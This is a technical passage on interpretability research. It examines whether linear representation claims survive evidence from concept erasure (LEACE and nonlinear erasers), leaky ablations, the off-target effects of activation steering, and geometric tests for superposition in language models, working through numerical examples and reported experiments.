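*LEACE* proves that if French and English texts have the same average activation vector, no linear probe trained with a convex loss, such as linear or logistic regression, can achieve a lower average loss than a constant prediction. Equal average activations give a linear probe the same average prediction for both languages. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on each language is at least as large as if it always gave that average prediction.

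This also rules out linear traces in overlapping features. If the layer is a sum of feature directions, u is the sum

u = Σⱼ (average of zⱼ in French texts − average of zⱼ in English texts) aⱼ

plus any difference in the residual. Suppose that "Belgian news" is active in 10 per cent of French texts and 2 per cent of English ones. It then adds 0.08 times its direction to u, and LEACE removes that contribution along with the rest. A feature that is equally common in both languages adds nothing, even if its direction is almost parallel to the French one. On the data used to fit the eraser, interference therefore can't leave a signal for a fitted linear probe to find.

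On new data it can leave a small one, because the eraser estimates u from a sample. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, derive a rough upper estimate of how well a linear probe could then do. They use the ranking score described earlier, on which 0.5 is guessing. The estimate is

Φ(√((d − 1) / (2np(1 − p))))

where n is the number of inputs used to fit the eraser and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At width 4,096 with p = 0.5, it gives 0.82 for 10,000 texts, 0.61 for 100,000 and 0.54 for a million.

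He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones, using four image models of width 768. On the fitting data, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 every time. On new people, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554. Each eraser saw about 93,000 images, for which the formula gives 0.55 if half the images have the attribute. Sampling error is therefore enough to explain why linear probes scored above 0.5 on new people, but it can't explain the nonlinear probes' scores, which were between 0.863 and 0.903.

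### A concept that activates either of two opposite features

Suppose a layer has one feature that adds +1 along some axis for very positive reviews and another that adds −1 for very negative reviews, while neutral reviews sit at 0. We want to erase the concept "expresses a strong opinion". If half the reviews are neutral and a quarter fall on each side, the opinionated and neutral reviews both average 0, like the French and English texts in the earlier example. LEACE therefore changes nothing, but a review's distance from 0 still reveals whether it expresses a strong opinion.

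A linear score is still useful here. A cut-off at 0.5 catches the positive reviews, misses the negative ones and classifies three quarters of all reviews correctly. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers probes trained on a convex loss, not every possible cut-off.

Linear representation holds for the positive and negative features, which each have a fixed direction. "Strong opinion" has no direction of its own, because it is true whenever either of them is active. A defender might argue that the two directions are opposite because the layer lacks space. In a wider layer, positive reviews could be at (1, 0), negative ones at (0, 1) and neutral ones at (0, 0), and a linear probe adding the two coordinates would read the concept exactly.

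Erasure is still incomplete in the wider layer. LEACE removes the diagonal direction (1, 1), which leaves the positive and negative reviews 0.71 to either side of the neutral ones, so a nonlinear probe can still pick them out by distance. Crowding can therefore explain why a linear probe fails before erasure, but not why information survives afterwards. The information survives because the two features are mutually exclusive and both depend on the concept.

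If the defender's account is right, erasing sentiment as a concept with three values (positive, negative and neutral) should remove both features and make the nonlinear probe fail too. If the probe still succeeds, the layer contains information about strong opinions that these two features don't account for.

When opposite features can occur together, the layer permanently loses some information. Samanta and colleagues point out that feature A at strength 0.3 produces the same activations as A at 0.6 with the opposite feature B at 0.3. No probe, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish those inputs.

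### Classes that differ only in their spread

Now suppose that one axis measures how favourably a text describes French politicians and another how favourably it describes British ones. French texts have a standard deviation of 3 on the first axis and 1 on the second, and English texts have the reverse. Both groups average 0 on both axes, so language has zero covariance with the activations and LEACE again changes nothing.

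If the two readings are normally distributed, a probe that compares their absolute values identifies the language correctly 79.5 per cent of the time. With ten such pairs of axes, a probe that compares the total squared readings is correct 99.9 per cent of the time. A nonlinear probe can combine many weak differences in spread to classify almost perfectly.

As in the review example, every feature in this layer has a fixed direction. Linear representation holds for the opinions about politicians, and the layer doesn't need a feature for language, because language only affects how much the opinions vary. But a network that encodes language nonlinearly, by stretching some parts of the activation vector in French texts and others in English ones, would produce the same pattern. A nonlinear probe can't distinguish the two cases.

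Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing the probe on texts about neither country's politics. If the probe was relying on the opinion features, its accuracy should fall to chance. If the network stretches its activations according to language, the probe should still identify the language. Researchers could also translate a text while keeping its opinions fixed. In the linear account the opinion features stay the same, whereas stretching changes them by an amount that depends on how strong the opinions are.

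### Erasing one of two correlated concepts

Information can also survive when both concepts have perpendicular directions and the layer has more than enough dimensions for them. For example, if one coordinate is 1 for French texts, another is 1 for texts about food, and most French texts are about food, the food coordinate can still help identify French texts after the French coordinate is erased.

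| Text | Share of texts | Language and topic coordinates | Remaining coordinate after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, food | 40% | (1, 1) | 0.4 |
| French, other topics | 10% | (1, 0) | −0.6 |
| English, food | 10% | (0, 1) | 1 |
| English, other topics | 40% | (0, 0) | 0 |

The difference between the French and English averages is u = (1, 0.6), because 80 per cent of French texts but only 20 per cent of English ones are about food. Ignoring a constant, LEACE subtracts u from each French text, which removes its language value and lowers its topic value by 0.6, and leaves English texts unchanged. Both languages now have an average topic value of 0.2, so a linear probe trained on all the texts can only guess the language.

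Among food texts, however, French ones are at 0.4 and English ones at 1, and the other topics have the same gap of 0.6. Given the topic, a linear probe can recover the language perfectly. A nonlinear probe can do so without the topic, since the four values are all different. Before the edit, the topic coordinate was the same for French and English food texts, so the eraser added the language information to it.

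He and colleagues prove that if two concepts are correlated, no eraser can make the average representation the same for every value of the first concept, both overall and within each value of the second, without destroying the linear signal for the second. They call the information about the first concept that remains within each value of the second conditional leakage.

The experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays. The concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, and the concept to keep was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that doctors often treat with such a tube. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with a ranking score of 0.886. After LEACE, attackers who saw only the activations of RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, scored 0.804. Although this is lower than 0.886, the activations still contained information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis,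 attackers scored 0.771, and a purely linear attacker scored 0.606.

Part of the linear attacker's success came from sampling error. When the researchers fitted the eraser on the same activations they then attacked, the linear scores fell to 0.564 for patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 for patients with it. A version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis lowered them to 0.502 and 0.483. It also left the diagnosis easier to read than ordinary LEACE did, with a ranking score of 0.865 compared with 0.731. The score before erasure was 0.907.

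A defender of linearity can therefore explain some surviving information without claiming that the layer is crowded. If this explanation is correct, the surviving signal will be linear within groups that share the correlated concept, and erasing within those groups will remove it.

### How much survives in trained networks

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) compares seven erasers on one set of photographs and three sets of texts. Pont and Garth chose settings that kept a linear probe for the erased concept below 55 per cent balanced accuracy, where chance is 50 per cent, and then tried stronger probes. The table converts their leakage scores to balanced accuracy. KRaM is a nonlinear eraser. The last column gives results for linear probes trained separately within each class of a correlated task, such as surgeons and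 nurses.

| Erased concept | Nonlinear probe, no erasure | Nonlinear probe after LEACE | Nonlinear probe after KRaM | Linear probes within classes after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background in bird photographs | 89.9% | 87.3% | 70.4% | 86.2% |
| Gender in biographies of surgeons and nurses | 99.4% | 99.0% | 88.3% | 97.5% |
| Dialect in tweets | 78.0% | 77.6% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Mentions of gender in online comments | 71.4% | 68.0% | 55.7% | 66.7% |

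LEACE barely hindered the nonlinear probes. On three of the four datasets, within-class linear probes scored within 1.5 points of them. The example of French and food texts suggests this result, since the erased concept matched the task label in 88 to 95 per cent of the training data. Much of the apparently nonlinear information may therefore be a linear signal that depends on the class. The comparison is imperfect because the within-class probes also received the true class of each input.

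Dialect is the exception, because the nonlinear probe beat the within-class probes by 8.5 points. The correlation with the task therefore explains less of what survived. The face photographs give stronger evidence of the same kind. Most of the attribute pairs were only weakly correlated, and for CLIP, one of the four image models, a linear attacker given the second attribute scored 0.579. The nonlinear attackers scored around 0.9. A defender would have to find many other correlated features to explain that gap, and He and colleagues conditioned on only one at a time.

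KRaM removed more information than LEACE but hurt performance on the task. A linear classifier told surgeons from nurses with 96.8 per cent accuracy before erasure, 76.6 per cent after LEACE and 68.2 per cent after KRaM.

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) tried to make the whole distribution of activations, not only the average, the same for every value of the concept. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for the projection that brings the distributions closest together while keeping a number of dimensions chosen by the researcher. The strongest version applies LEACE first. On BERT activations for about 400,000 biographies, it cut a nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender from 99.4 to 55.9 per cent, close to the 53.5 per cent expected from guessing.

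To erase gender, LEOPARD kept only 150 of the 768 dimensions. Accuracy at predicting a person's occupation fell from 80.0 to 65.5 per cent, whereas in a similar test LEACE removed a single dimension and lowered accuracy by 2 points. If gender had one direction and varied independently of everything else, deleting that direction would have been enough. The need to remove 618 dimensions suggests that many parts of the activations vary with gender, but either a nonlinear encoding or many linear features related to gender would cause this.

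Saillenfest and Lemberger's results also depend on how many dimensions the method removes. In Pont and Garth's comparison, a nonlinear probe still identified gender with 99 per cent balanced accuracy after LEOPARD. They chose settings that met the limit on linear leakage and otherwise preserved task performance, so they had little reason to remove many dimensions.

Simai and colleagues train an encoder to make its output as independent of the concept as possible, and a decoder to reconstruct the activations from that output and the concept's value. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the independence exact, no probe can recover the concept from the encoder's output, and the output keeps all the other information in the activations. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of that other information, an assumption they acknowledge is idealised.

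If a layer is a sum of feature directions and a concept is independent of the other features, linear erasure removes every trace of that concept, so information that survived LEACE would be evidence of nonlinear encoding. We can't draw that inference from the biographies, because gender and occupation are not independent. A better test would use texts in which researchers vary the concept independently of everything else they can control.

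Even a failed nonlinear probe doesn't prove that the information is gone. *LEACE* raises the possibility that activations encode a concept cryptographically, in which case no practical probe could read it. It conjectures that blocking every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations requires knowing in detail how the data arose.

### When behaviour survives an ablation

In an ablation, researchers delete a direction from the activations while the model is running, using x′ = x − (x · v)v, where v has length 1. Sometimes the behaviour persists. For example, a model may keep answering in French after they delete its "French" direction. Unlike a probe's success, this "leaky" result also depends on what later layers do with the edited activations. A poor estimate of the direction, redundant copies of the concept and compensation by later layers can all cause it.

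A poor estimate leaves part of the concept in place. In the earlier example with 100 other active features at width 4,096, estimating the French direction from n texts in each language adds a random error with a squared length of about 200/n. Deleting the estimated direction then leaves this much of the true one:

| Texts in each language | Share of the French vector's length that survives |
|---|---|
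| 50 | 89% |
| 500 | 53% |
| 5,000 | 20% |
| 50,000 | 6% |

As with the probe errors in that example, a larger sample would fix the leak.

When INLP needs many rounds to erase a concept, the cause may be poorly chosen directions rather than redundancy. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions in word vectors. But later work found that a single projection hides gender about as well as 35 INLP rounds, so those directions were probably not separate copies. *LEACE* reports a similar contrast for parts of speech in BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds and a classifier still beat guessing, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions.

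A network can write the same concept along two directions. Within one layer, LEACE removes the linear trace of both at once because u contains both. Ablating v can still miss one copy if researchers estimated v from texts that activate only the other. An edit to a single layer and position cannot remove copies in other layers or at other words in the text.

*LEACE* introduced concept scrubbing, which erases a concept from the input of every layer. Erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. SAL, an older erasure method, raised the loss to 3.24, worse than predicting words from their frequency alone, probably because it also damaged other features. In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time had only a mild effect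 before layer 8. The two experiments used different models, so they don't establish that redundancy made the single-layer edits ineffective.

Later layers can also use the nonlinear information that remains to make an erased concept linearly readable again. In the review example, this takes only two ReLU neurons in the next layer, one computing ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x). Their sum is the distance from 0, which represents the concept "strong opinion" linearly. A linear probe for this concept would fail at the erased layer and succeed one layer later.

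Editing one layer changes the activations in all later ones, so erasers fitted to the unedited model can miss part of the concept. *LEACE* addresses this with concept scrubbing, which fits and applies an eraser at each layer before moving to the next. Its language-model tests all used this procedure, so they don't show how much linear signal the later layers would otherwise have regained.

A network can retain information about a feature it no longer reports. Samanta and colleagues trained 100 small networks to stop reporting a feature B that pointed in the opposite direction to a feature A, while holding fixed the weights that write the features into the layer. The output's ranking score for B fell to 0.505, but restoring a single constant to its earlier value raised it to 0.815. In a separate set of networks, they let the writing weights change as well, and the score after the same repair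 was only 0.501.

Taking the absolute value of B's hidden score made the output much larger, but its ranking score was 0.159, far worse than guessing. This happened because the output now responded more strongly to A than to B. Anyone testing whether an erased concept has returned therefore needs inputs that lack the concept.

The table sets out what each explanation of a leaky ablation predicts and how far these experiments have tested it.

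| Explanation | Prediction | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Poor estimate of the direction | The behaviour weakens when researchers estimate v from more data or from class averages | Tested with probes on word vectors, but not with behaviour |
| Redundant copies | The behaviour stops only when every copy is gone, and a linear probe finds the concept in the copies that remain | Partly tested: erasing at every layer does great damage, but there is no single-layer comparison in the same models |
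| Compensation by later layers | A new linear probe fails right after the edit but succeeds at a later layer | Not tested; *LEACE* corrects for changes in later layers without measuring their effect |
| Interference from overlapping features | The behaviour survives mainly on texts where particular neighbouring features are active, and deleting those features as well stops it | Not tested |

For interference to explain the surviving information, the neighbouring features must also be related to the concept. A neighbour that is equally common in French and English texts could still push the model towards French after the ablation, but it would do so just as often on English text. If the model keeps answering in French only when the prompt is in French, an unrelated neighbour can't be the cause.

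## Off-target effects of steering

Steering tests the interference defence more directly than probing or erasure does. Researchers choose the interfering vector and its length, so before running the experiment they can calculate the side effects that overlap should cause. When a probe fails, by contrast, nobody knows which features disturbed it or how strongly.

### What crowding alone would do

Let v be a steering direction of length 1 and bⱼ the vector that reads feature j. Steering changes the activation vector from x to x + αv, and the reading becomes

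bⱼ · (x + αv) = bⱼ · x + α(bⱼ · v)

The shift, α(bⱼ · v), is proportional to α and does not depend on x, so it is the same in every text. This is a first-order prediction, because it ignores anything later layers do to the change.

If the feature directions are random, the overlap bⱼ · v is typically about 1/√d, or 1/64 at width 4,096. Steering with α = 1, which takes a feature such as "French" from absent to present, therefore shifts other readings by about 0.016. At α = 10 the typical shift is 0.16, so a shift of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations from zero. About 1,400 of a million features shift at least that far, half of them up and half down. That number rises from practically none at α = 5 to about 110,000 at α = 20.

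A steering strength of 10 is large. If a text activates 100 features of strength 1, their sum has a length of about 10, so steering adds a vector about as long as that sum. Ordinary interference makes nearly 700 absent features read above 0.5 before steering, and this number rises to nearly 12,000 afterwards.

A feature chosen in advance has only about a 1 in 700 chance of shifting by 0.5 or more. A behaviour that depends on many features shifts no more than this, relative to the length of its reading vector, because the combined vector is just one more direction. Packing noise, the overlap that arises only because unrelated features share too few dimensions, should therefore cause many tiny side effects and a few larger ones, all unrelated in meaning to the steered concept. A researcher who checked 66 other behaviours would find a shift of 0.5 or more in about one experiment in eleven.

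### The measured effects are larger and more organised

The side effects that Ong and colleagues measured in three language models do not look like packing noise. Under packing noise, unrelated features would overlap only by chance, as a random direction does with everything else. But the median significant effect was about thirty times as large as the effect of steering in a random direction, even though they applied the random directions at 7.5 times the normal strength.

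This control experiment was small, but the gap is wide. Crowding alone could make typical overlaps 30 times larger only if the features shared 900 times fewer dimensions, or about five instead of 4,096. Claiming that the behaviours share only five dimensions would mean giving up the defence that they are unrelated features that ran out of space.

The effects also follow a few common patterns. One pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in the table of effects. Steering that makes answers more elaborate raises initiative, explanation and the use of examples together, and lowers concision. On the smallest model, steering towards clearer explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points on the four-point scale, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92. A standard measure of the number of independent patterns in a table gives fewer than five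 for these effects, compared with 23 to 26 when Ong and colleagues shuffled the entries.

The concentration of steering effects in one main pattern comes from steering, not only from scoring 67 behaviours that partly mean the same thing. In unsteered answers, the largest pattern accounts for only 9 to 10 per cent of the variance, and answer length explains at most 19 per cent of the steering effects. The concentration also doesn't closely follow the way behaviours vary together in ordinary answers, so correlations between behaviours don't fully explain it. Roughly half of the significant effects lie mostly outside the main pattern.

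*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark, found similar unevenness. It applied five steering methods to three models to reduce refusals, hallucination or bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Its effectiveness score is the share of the gap to 100 per cent that steering closes, so a model that improves from 60 to 80 per cent scores 0.5. Its entanglement score is the root-mean-square change across all datasets outside the target area. With two such datasets, a rise of 3 points on one and a fall of 4 on the other would give an entanglement of about 3.5 points.

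Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2 per cent in every case. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and moral and political judgements changed most, by over 10 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 per cent on the other models. Packing noise doesn't explain why steering would affect reasoning less. Part of the difference may come from the tests, since a multiple-choice score changes only when a shift is large enough to change an answer.

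Other results in this benchmark do look haphazard. Steering against hallucination shifted one model's political views by up to 25 per cent to the right and another's by up to 28 per cent to the left. On Llama-3.1-8B, two methods for reducing made-up facts had opposite effects on how often the model contradicted the text it was given. Random overlaps would produce such reversals, because different networks place unrelated features differently, but so would steering vectors that had picked up different unwanted concepts.

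Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition causes the side effects, but call this a "candidate hypothesis". They write that establishing it would require isolating the overlapping components behind each side effect and showing that the steering direction contains them. This is a fair use of the defence because they describe a test that could count against their claim.

Comparing steering with prompting helps to show which side effects belong to the concept itself. A prompt to express a concept changes activations only in ways that text normally does, so its side effects probably come with the concept. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. It used a language model to rate from 0 to 2 how clearly each answer expressed the target concept. It combined eleven other measures, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics,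 safety and bias, into a side-effect score. No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects.

On the smaller model, prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.11, both on a scale from 0 to 2. Steering with the difference between average activations with and without the concept raised the concept rating by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27. Steering therefore reduced relevance more than twice as much as prompting while raising the concept rating about a third as much, and interference or a rival explanation has to account for the extra loss of relevance.

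### Overlaps that recur in different models

The side effects described so far mostly involve behaviours that a person would expect to be related. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for side effects between seemingly unrelated concepts. They used sparse autoencoders with 32,768 directions each for two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, and defined interference as the cosine similarity between two directions. They had a language model describe each feature, grouped features with similar descriptions, and paired features from different groups.

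Steering along one feature of a pair moved the model's next-word predictions towards words typical of the other. The shift grew with the cosine similarity between the two features, even after controlling for how similar their descriptions were. This supports the first-order calculation and is the closest match so far to what a defender means by interference.

Results from a second method weaken the support. The researchers steered along a gradient instead of the autoencoder's direction for a feature. This gradient measures how the layer's activations affect one of the feature's typical words. The effects were about ten times larger but hardly depended on the overlap. The target feature's own gradient also worked less well than those of the interfering features, and overlap between autoencoder directions doesn't explain that result.

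More surprisingly, Gong and colleagues found 459,229 feature pairs that occur in both models, have a cosine similarity above 0.4 and have very different descriptions. Pythia-70M's layers have width 512, where the cosine similarity between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.044, so 0.4 is about nine standard deviations from zero. Random placement would produce no pairs this similar among the roughly 500 million in one autoencoder.

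Two language models judged the pairs, and at least one of them found a plausible link in only 27.7 per cent of cases. In a stricter comparison, one of the models chose which of two pairs was more closely related. Both pairs had equally dissimilar descriptions, but only one had a high overlap. The model chose the high-overlap pair 64.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. So the overlapping features are somewhat related in ways their descriptions don't capture. Gong and colleagues give the example of "Beethoven" and expressions of frustration, which may occur together because writers often mention his deafness.

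The researchers also tested whether the overlaps carry over to larger models. They took snippets of text that activate the interfering features in the small models and placed them before prompts for Llama and Gemma models. With Llama-3.1-70B, words for places were among the 30 most likely next words 28.2 per cent of the time, compared with 24.5 per cent after random snippets. For science words, the figures were 48.2 and 42.2 per cent. These gains are statistically significant but small, and several other kinds of feature showed no clear transfer. In GPT-2-Small, snippets from weakly overlapping features worked slightly better than those from strongly overlapping ones for places, numbers and science.

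In a conference summary, Gong and colleagues conclude that superposition in language models is "NOT random". The evidence that this holds in large models is modest, but the overlaps shared by small models are hard to dismiss. They undermine the noise law √(k/d), which assumes that features overlap only by chance. If separately trained networks develop the same large overlaps, the training data probably cause them, and anyone who defends a linear representation claim by appealing to interference has to measure the overlaps instead of assuming their size.

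This also makes the defence easier to test, because an overlap found in one model yields a prediction about another. Stevinson and colleagues saw this in small classifiers, where attacks transferred between networks once correlations in the data forced them to arrange features similarly. Counting how often "Beethoven" and frustration occur together in the training text would show whether such pairs are correlated features that the annotators missed.

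### When steering should have no side effects

Park and colleagues predict the opposite, that a correct steering vector leaves concepts that are causally separable from its target completely unchanged. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, since a word that becomes French cannot also become Russian.

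The proof rests on how a language model chooses its next word. The model multiplies its final activation vector x by an output vector γ for each word, and the difference between two words' scores gives their log-odds:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = x · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

Adding αv changes these log-odds by α times the dot product of v with the difference between the output vectors. This is the first-order calculation again, but it is exact here because no layers follow. A steering vector for gender does not affect capitalisation if it is perpendicular to γ(King) − γ(king), and the corresponding condition applies to every other separable concept.

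To find such a vector, Park and colleagues introduce the causal inner product, a way of measuring angles under which separable concepts are perpendicular. They assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French reveals almost nothing about whether it is feminine. The inner product of two concept directions g and h is then

g · Σ⁻¹h

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors of all words. The steering vector for a concept with direction g is Σ⁻¹g.

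In the two-feature example, suppose gender has direction a₁ = (1, 0), capitalisation has direction a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the two vary independently across words with variance 1. Then Σ⁻¹a₁ is (1, −0.75), the same vector that earlier read feature 1 without cross-talk. Steering along a₁ raises capitalisation by 0.6 for every unit of gender, while steering along (1, −0.75) doesn't change it.

Park and colleagues estimated directions for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, and the exceptions tended to be pairs of related concepts, such as different verb endings. Adding the gender vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but left the odds of "King" over "king" unchanged.

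The near-perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they seem. Lee and colleagues report later work showing that random concepts also become nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces, and that rescaling by the covariance can make random vectors nearly perpendicular. The steering experiment is more informative because it measures the model's output, but the theorem covers only the last layer.

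Crowding also limits the theorem. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, point out that no inner product can make all separable concepts perpendicular once they outnumber the dimensions. A defender of linear representation claims can use this to explain why steering always has some side effects, but it can't explain large ones, because the overlap that crowding forces is small.

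### Rival explanations

Off-target effects could also come from an impure steering vector rather than from interference. Such a vector has picked up other concepts from its examples, as a "French" direction does when most of the French examples are recipes. Ong and colleagues found a hint of this contamination. The best measure of similarity between steering directions explained 19 to 23 per cent of the variance in side effects, but only 0.5 to 3 per cent after they removed the component the directions had most in common.

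The component might be a real feature, such as elaborateness, that happened to vary in every set of examples. If so, new examples that hold elaborateness constant would remove its side effects, but interference between the true directions would remain.

Side effects may also arise because steering pushes activations outside the range that later layers received in training. Siu and colleagues normally discarded settings that changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. But excessive strength doesn't explain the results of Ong and colleagues, who used only strengths at which the text stayed coherent. Within that range, the effects were close to proportional to steering strength, and allowing for curvature typically explained only 6 to 8 per cent more of the variance.

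The direction of steering also matters at low strength. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores it was not meant to change, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. General damage from abnormal activations would lower scores whichever way the vector pointed.

Nonlinear later layers are harder to rule out. To first order, a given vector should shift a reading equally in every text, but Yang and colleagues found that the damage depends on the input. They built steering vectors from English data and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With the difference-of-averages method on the smaller model, the concept rating rose by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages. Relevance fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. Either later layers respond differently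 to the same vector in different texts, or answers in the other languages start closer to the point where they break down.

Gao and colleagues try to explain why texts respond differently to steering while keeping the representation linear. In their account, the change that would make a given text express a concept is a sum of several overlapping concept vectors. Whether a steering vector helps or hinders depends on how its component perpendicular to that change combines with those vectors. With more concepts than dimensions, different combinations of concepts can produce the same change, so they argue that nobody can reliably predict from the vectors alone how an individual text will respond.

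They tested this on 100 concepts. They compared pairs of texts to see whether the concept first appeared at more similar steering strengths when the required changes were more similar. The correlation was −0.034, which they count as support. This support is weak, because many other accounts, including nonlinear encoding, are also compatible with no correlation.

The argument for unpredictability also assumes that any number of concepts may change at once. If only a few change, sparse decoding can in principle identify which ones. Critics can therefore still ask defenders who cite crowding to predict the off-target effects.

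Gao and colleagues did find a systematic effect in another experiment. When they shrank the sideways part of the steering vector, the output stayed coherent at higher strengths, but the concept appeared later. An impure steering vector could behave the same way, since its sideways part would contain other concepts.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Testing the defence requires calculating the overlaps and writing down the side effects they imply before steering. Ong and colleagues did much of this. For each behaviour, they trained a linear probe on unsteered answers, and one of their forecasts is the dot product of the steering direction with that probe, which is the first-order prediction.

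They scored each forecast by its rank correlation with the measured side effects of steering directions that were not used to produce the forecast. A score of 1 means the forecast ranked the side effects in the correct order, and 0 means no relation.

| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the two steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Steering direction times probe (first-order prediction) | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
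| The same, after a linear map to the later layer where the probe reads | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe applied to the actual change in activations | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Reading vector fitted to the side effects of other steering directions | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Highest score that measurement noise allows | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The usual check for off-target effects, the similarity between two steering directions, does worst on both Gemma models. One reason is that the similarity is the same whichever of the two behaviours researchers steer. Among pairs where steering each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18 to 26 per cent had effects of opposite sign. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

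Such asymmetry refutes the similarity check but is compatible with linear interference. For example, if the directions are again a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), later layers could read the features with b₁ = (1, −1) and b₂ = (0.5, 0.875). Each vector reads its own feature with strength 1, but steering along a₁ raises the reading of feature 2 by 0.5, while steering along a₂ lowers the reading of feature 1 by 0.2.

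The first-order prediction is informative but leaves most of the ordering unexplained. Most of the shortfall comes from the probes. Even when Ong and colleagues steered the model and applied the probes to the resulting change in activations, the correlation stayed at 0.45 or below. Vectors fitted to the side effects of other steering directions, which are also linear, did much better. So a large part of the side effects depends linearly on the change in activations, but along different vectors from those that ordinary probes find.

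Park and colleagues suggest that a probe might point the wrong way because of correlations in the training data. If most French texts in the data were about men, for example, a probe for French would also learn to use gender. Conversely, in Nadaf's experiments, some directions steered a model even though simple decoders could not read the answer.

Overlap predicts the sign of an effect better than its size. The forecast with the linear map got the sign right for 68 to 78 per cent of the tenth of effects it ranked strongest, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. Plain similarity between directions did almost as well on its own strongest tenth, at 66 to 75 per cent. The size depended mainly on which behaviour the researchers measured, which alone explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variation in size.

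A successful forecast would not show that a shortage of dimensions causes the overlap, since correlated concepts and impure vectors also produce overlap. Researchers could separate the causes by repeating the experiment and changing one thing at a time. Reversing the vector should reverse every side effect that comes from overlap, but not damage from abnormal activations. Re-estimating the vector from different examples should change the side effects that come from impurity. Prompting for the concept should reproduce the side effects that come from correlated concepts.

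If a side effect matches the forecast at the steered layer but not in the output, later layers have altered it. Packing noise is a possible explanation only for effects that remain unexplained after all these checks and are about as small as the first-order calculation gives for random directions.

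## Direct tests for superposition in language models

The interference defence assumes that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The defence uses this assumption to explain probe errors, traces of erased concepts and side effects of steering, so those results can't also be evidence for it. Researchers have looked for independent evidence in the angles between concepts, in models of different widths, in the effects of small changes to activations, and in what sparse autoencoders find and miss.

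### Nearly perpendicular concepts

Superposition theory predicts that unrelated features have nearly perpendicular directions. Finding such directions is weak evidence for the theory, because two random directions in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular too. At width 2,048, the width of Google's Gemma-2B, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.022, which is 1.3 degrees from a right angle.

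In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues extended their earlier work on pairs such as "king" and "queen" to categories. In Gemma-2B, the vector for "animal" was perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and sets of categories formed regular shapes with one corner for each category.

Golechha and colleagues (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on other inputs. "Joy" was perpendicular to "sadness", although opposites should point in opposite directions. Categories that each contained about 100 unrelated objects gave the same right angles and shapes, as did a random, untrained output matrix.

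Much of this comes from the causal inner product, which pushes the vectors for individual words towards right angles. Suppose six words a to f have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and we invent a category "blegg" for a, b and c. If the category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, its dot products with a and with itself are both 1/3. The difference between a and "blegg" is therefore perpendicular to "blegg", as with "mammal" and "animal", although the category means nothing.

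Park and colleagues also compared "animal" with a random vector, which is not perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and that random vector. Lee and colleagues object that this contrast is trivial, because subtracting a random vector always leaves a component along the random vector.

The 27 concepts that Park and colleagues measured in LLaMA-2 fit into 4,096 dimensions without overlap, so right angles between them would not establish superposition even if training had produced those angles. Departures from the random pattern are more informative. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that the directions learned by sparse autoencoders are not randomly arranged, and that features which occur together cluster. This makes the noise law √(k/d) less reliable, but it doesn't show how many features the layer holds.

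### Width and prediction error

A stronger test is whether overlap affects how well a model predicts text. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, started with the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues and gave its features unequal frequencies. They controlled superposition by adding a training term that either shrank the feature vectors or pushed their lengths towards 1.

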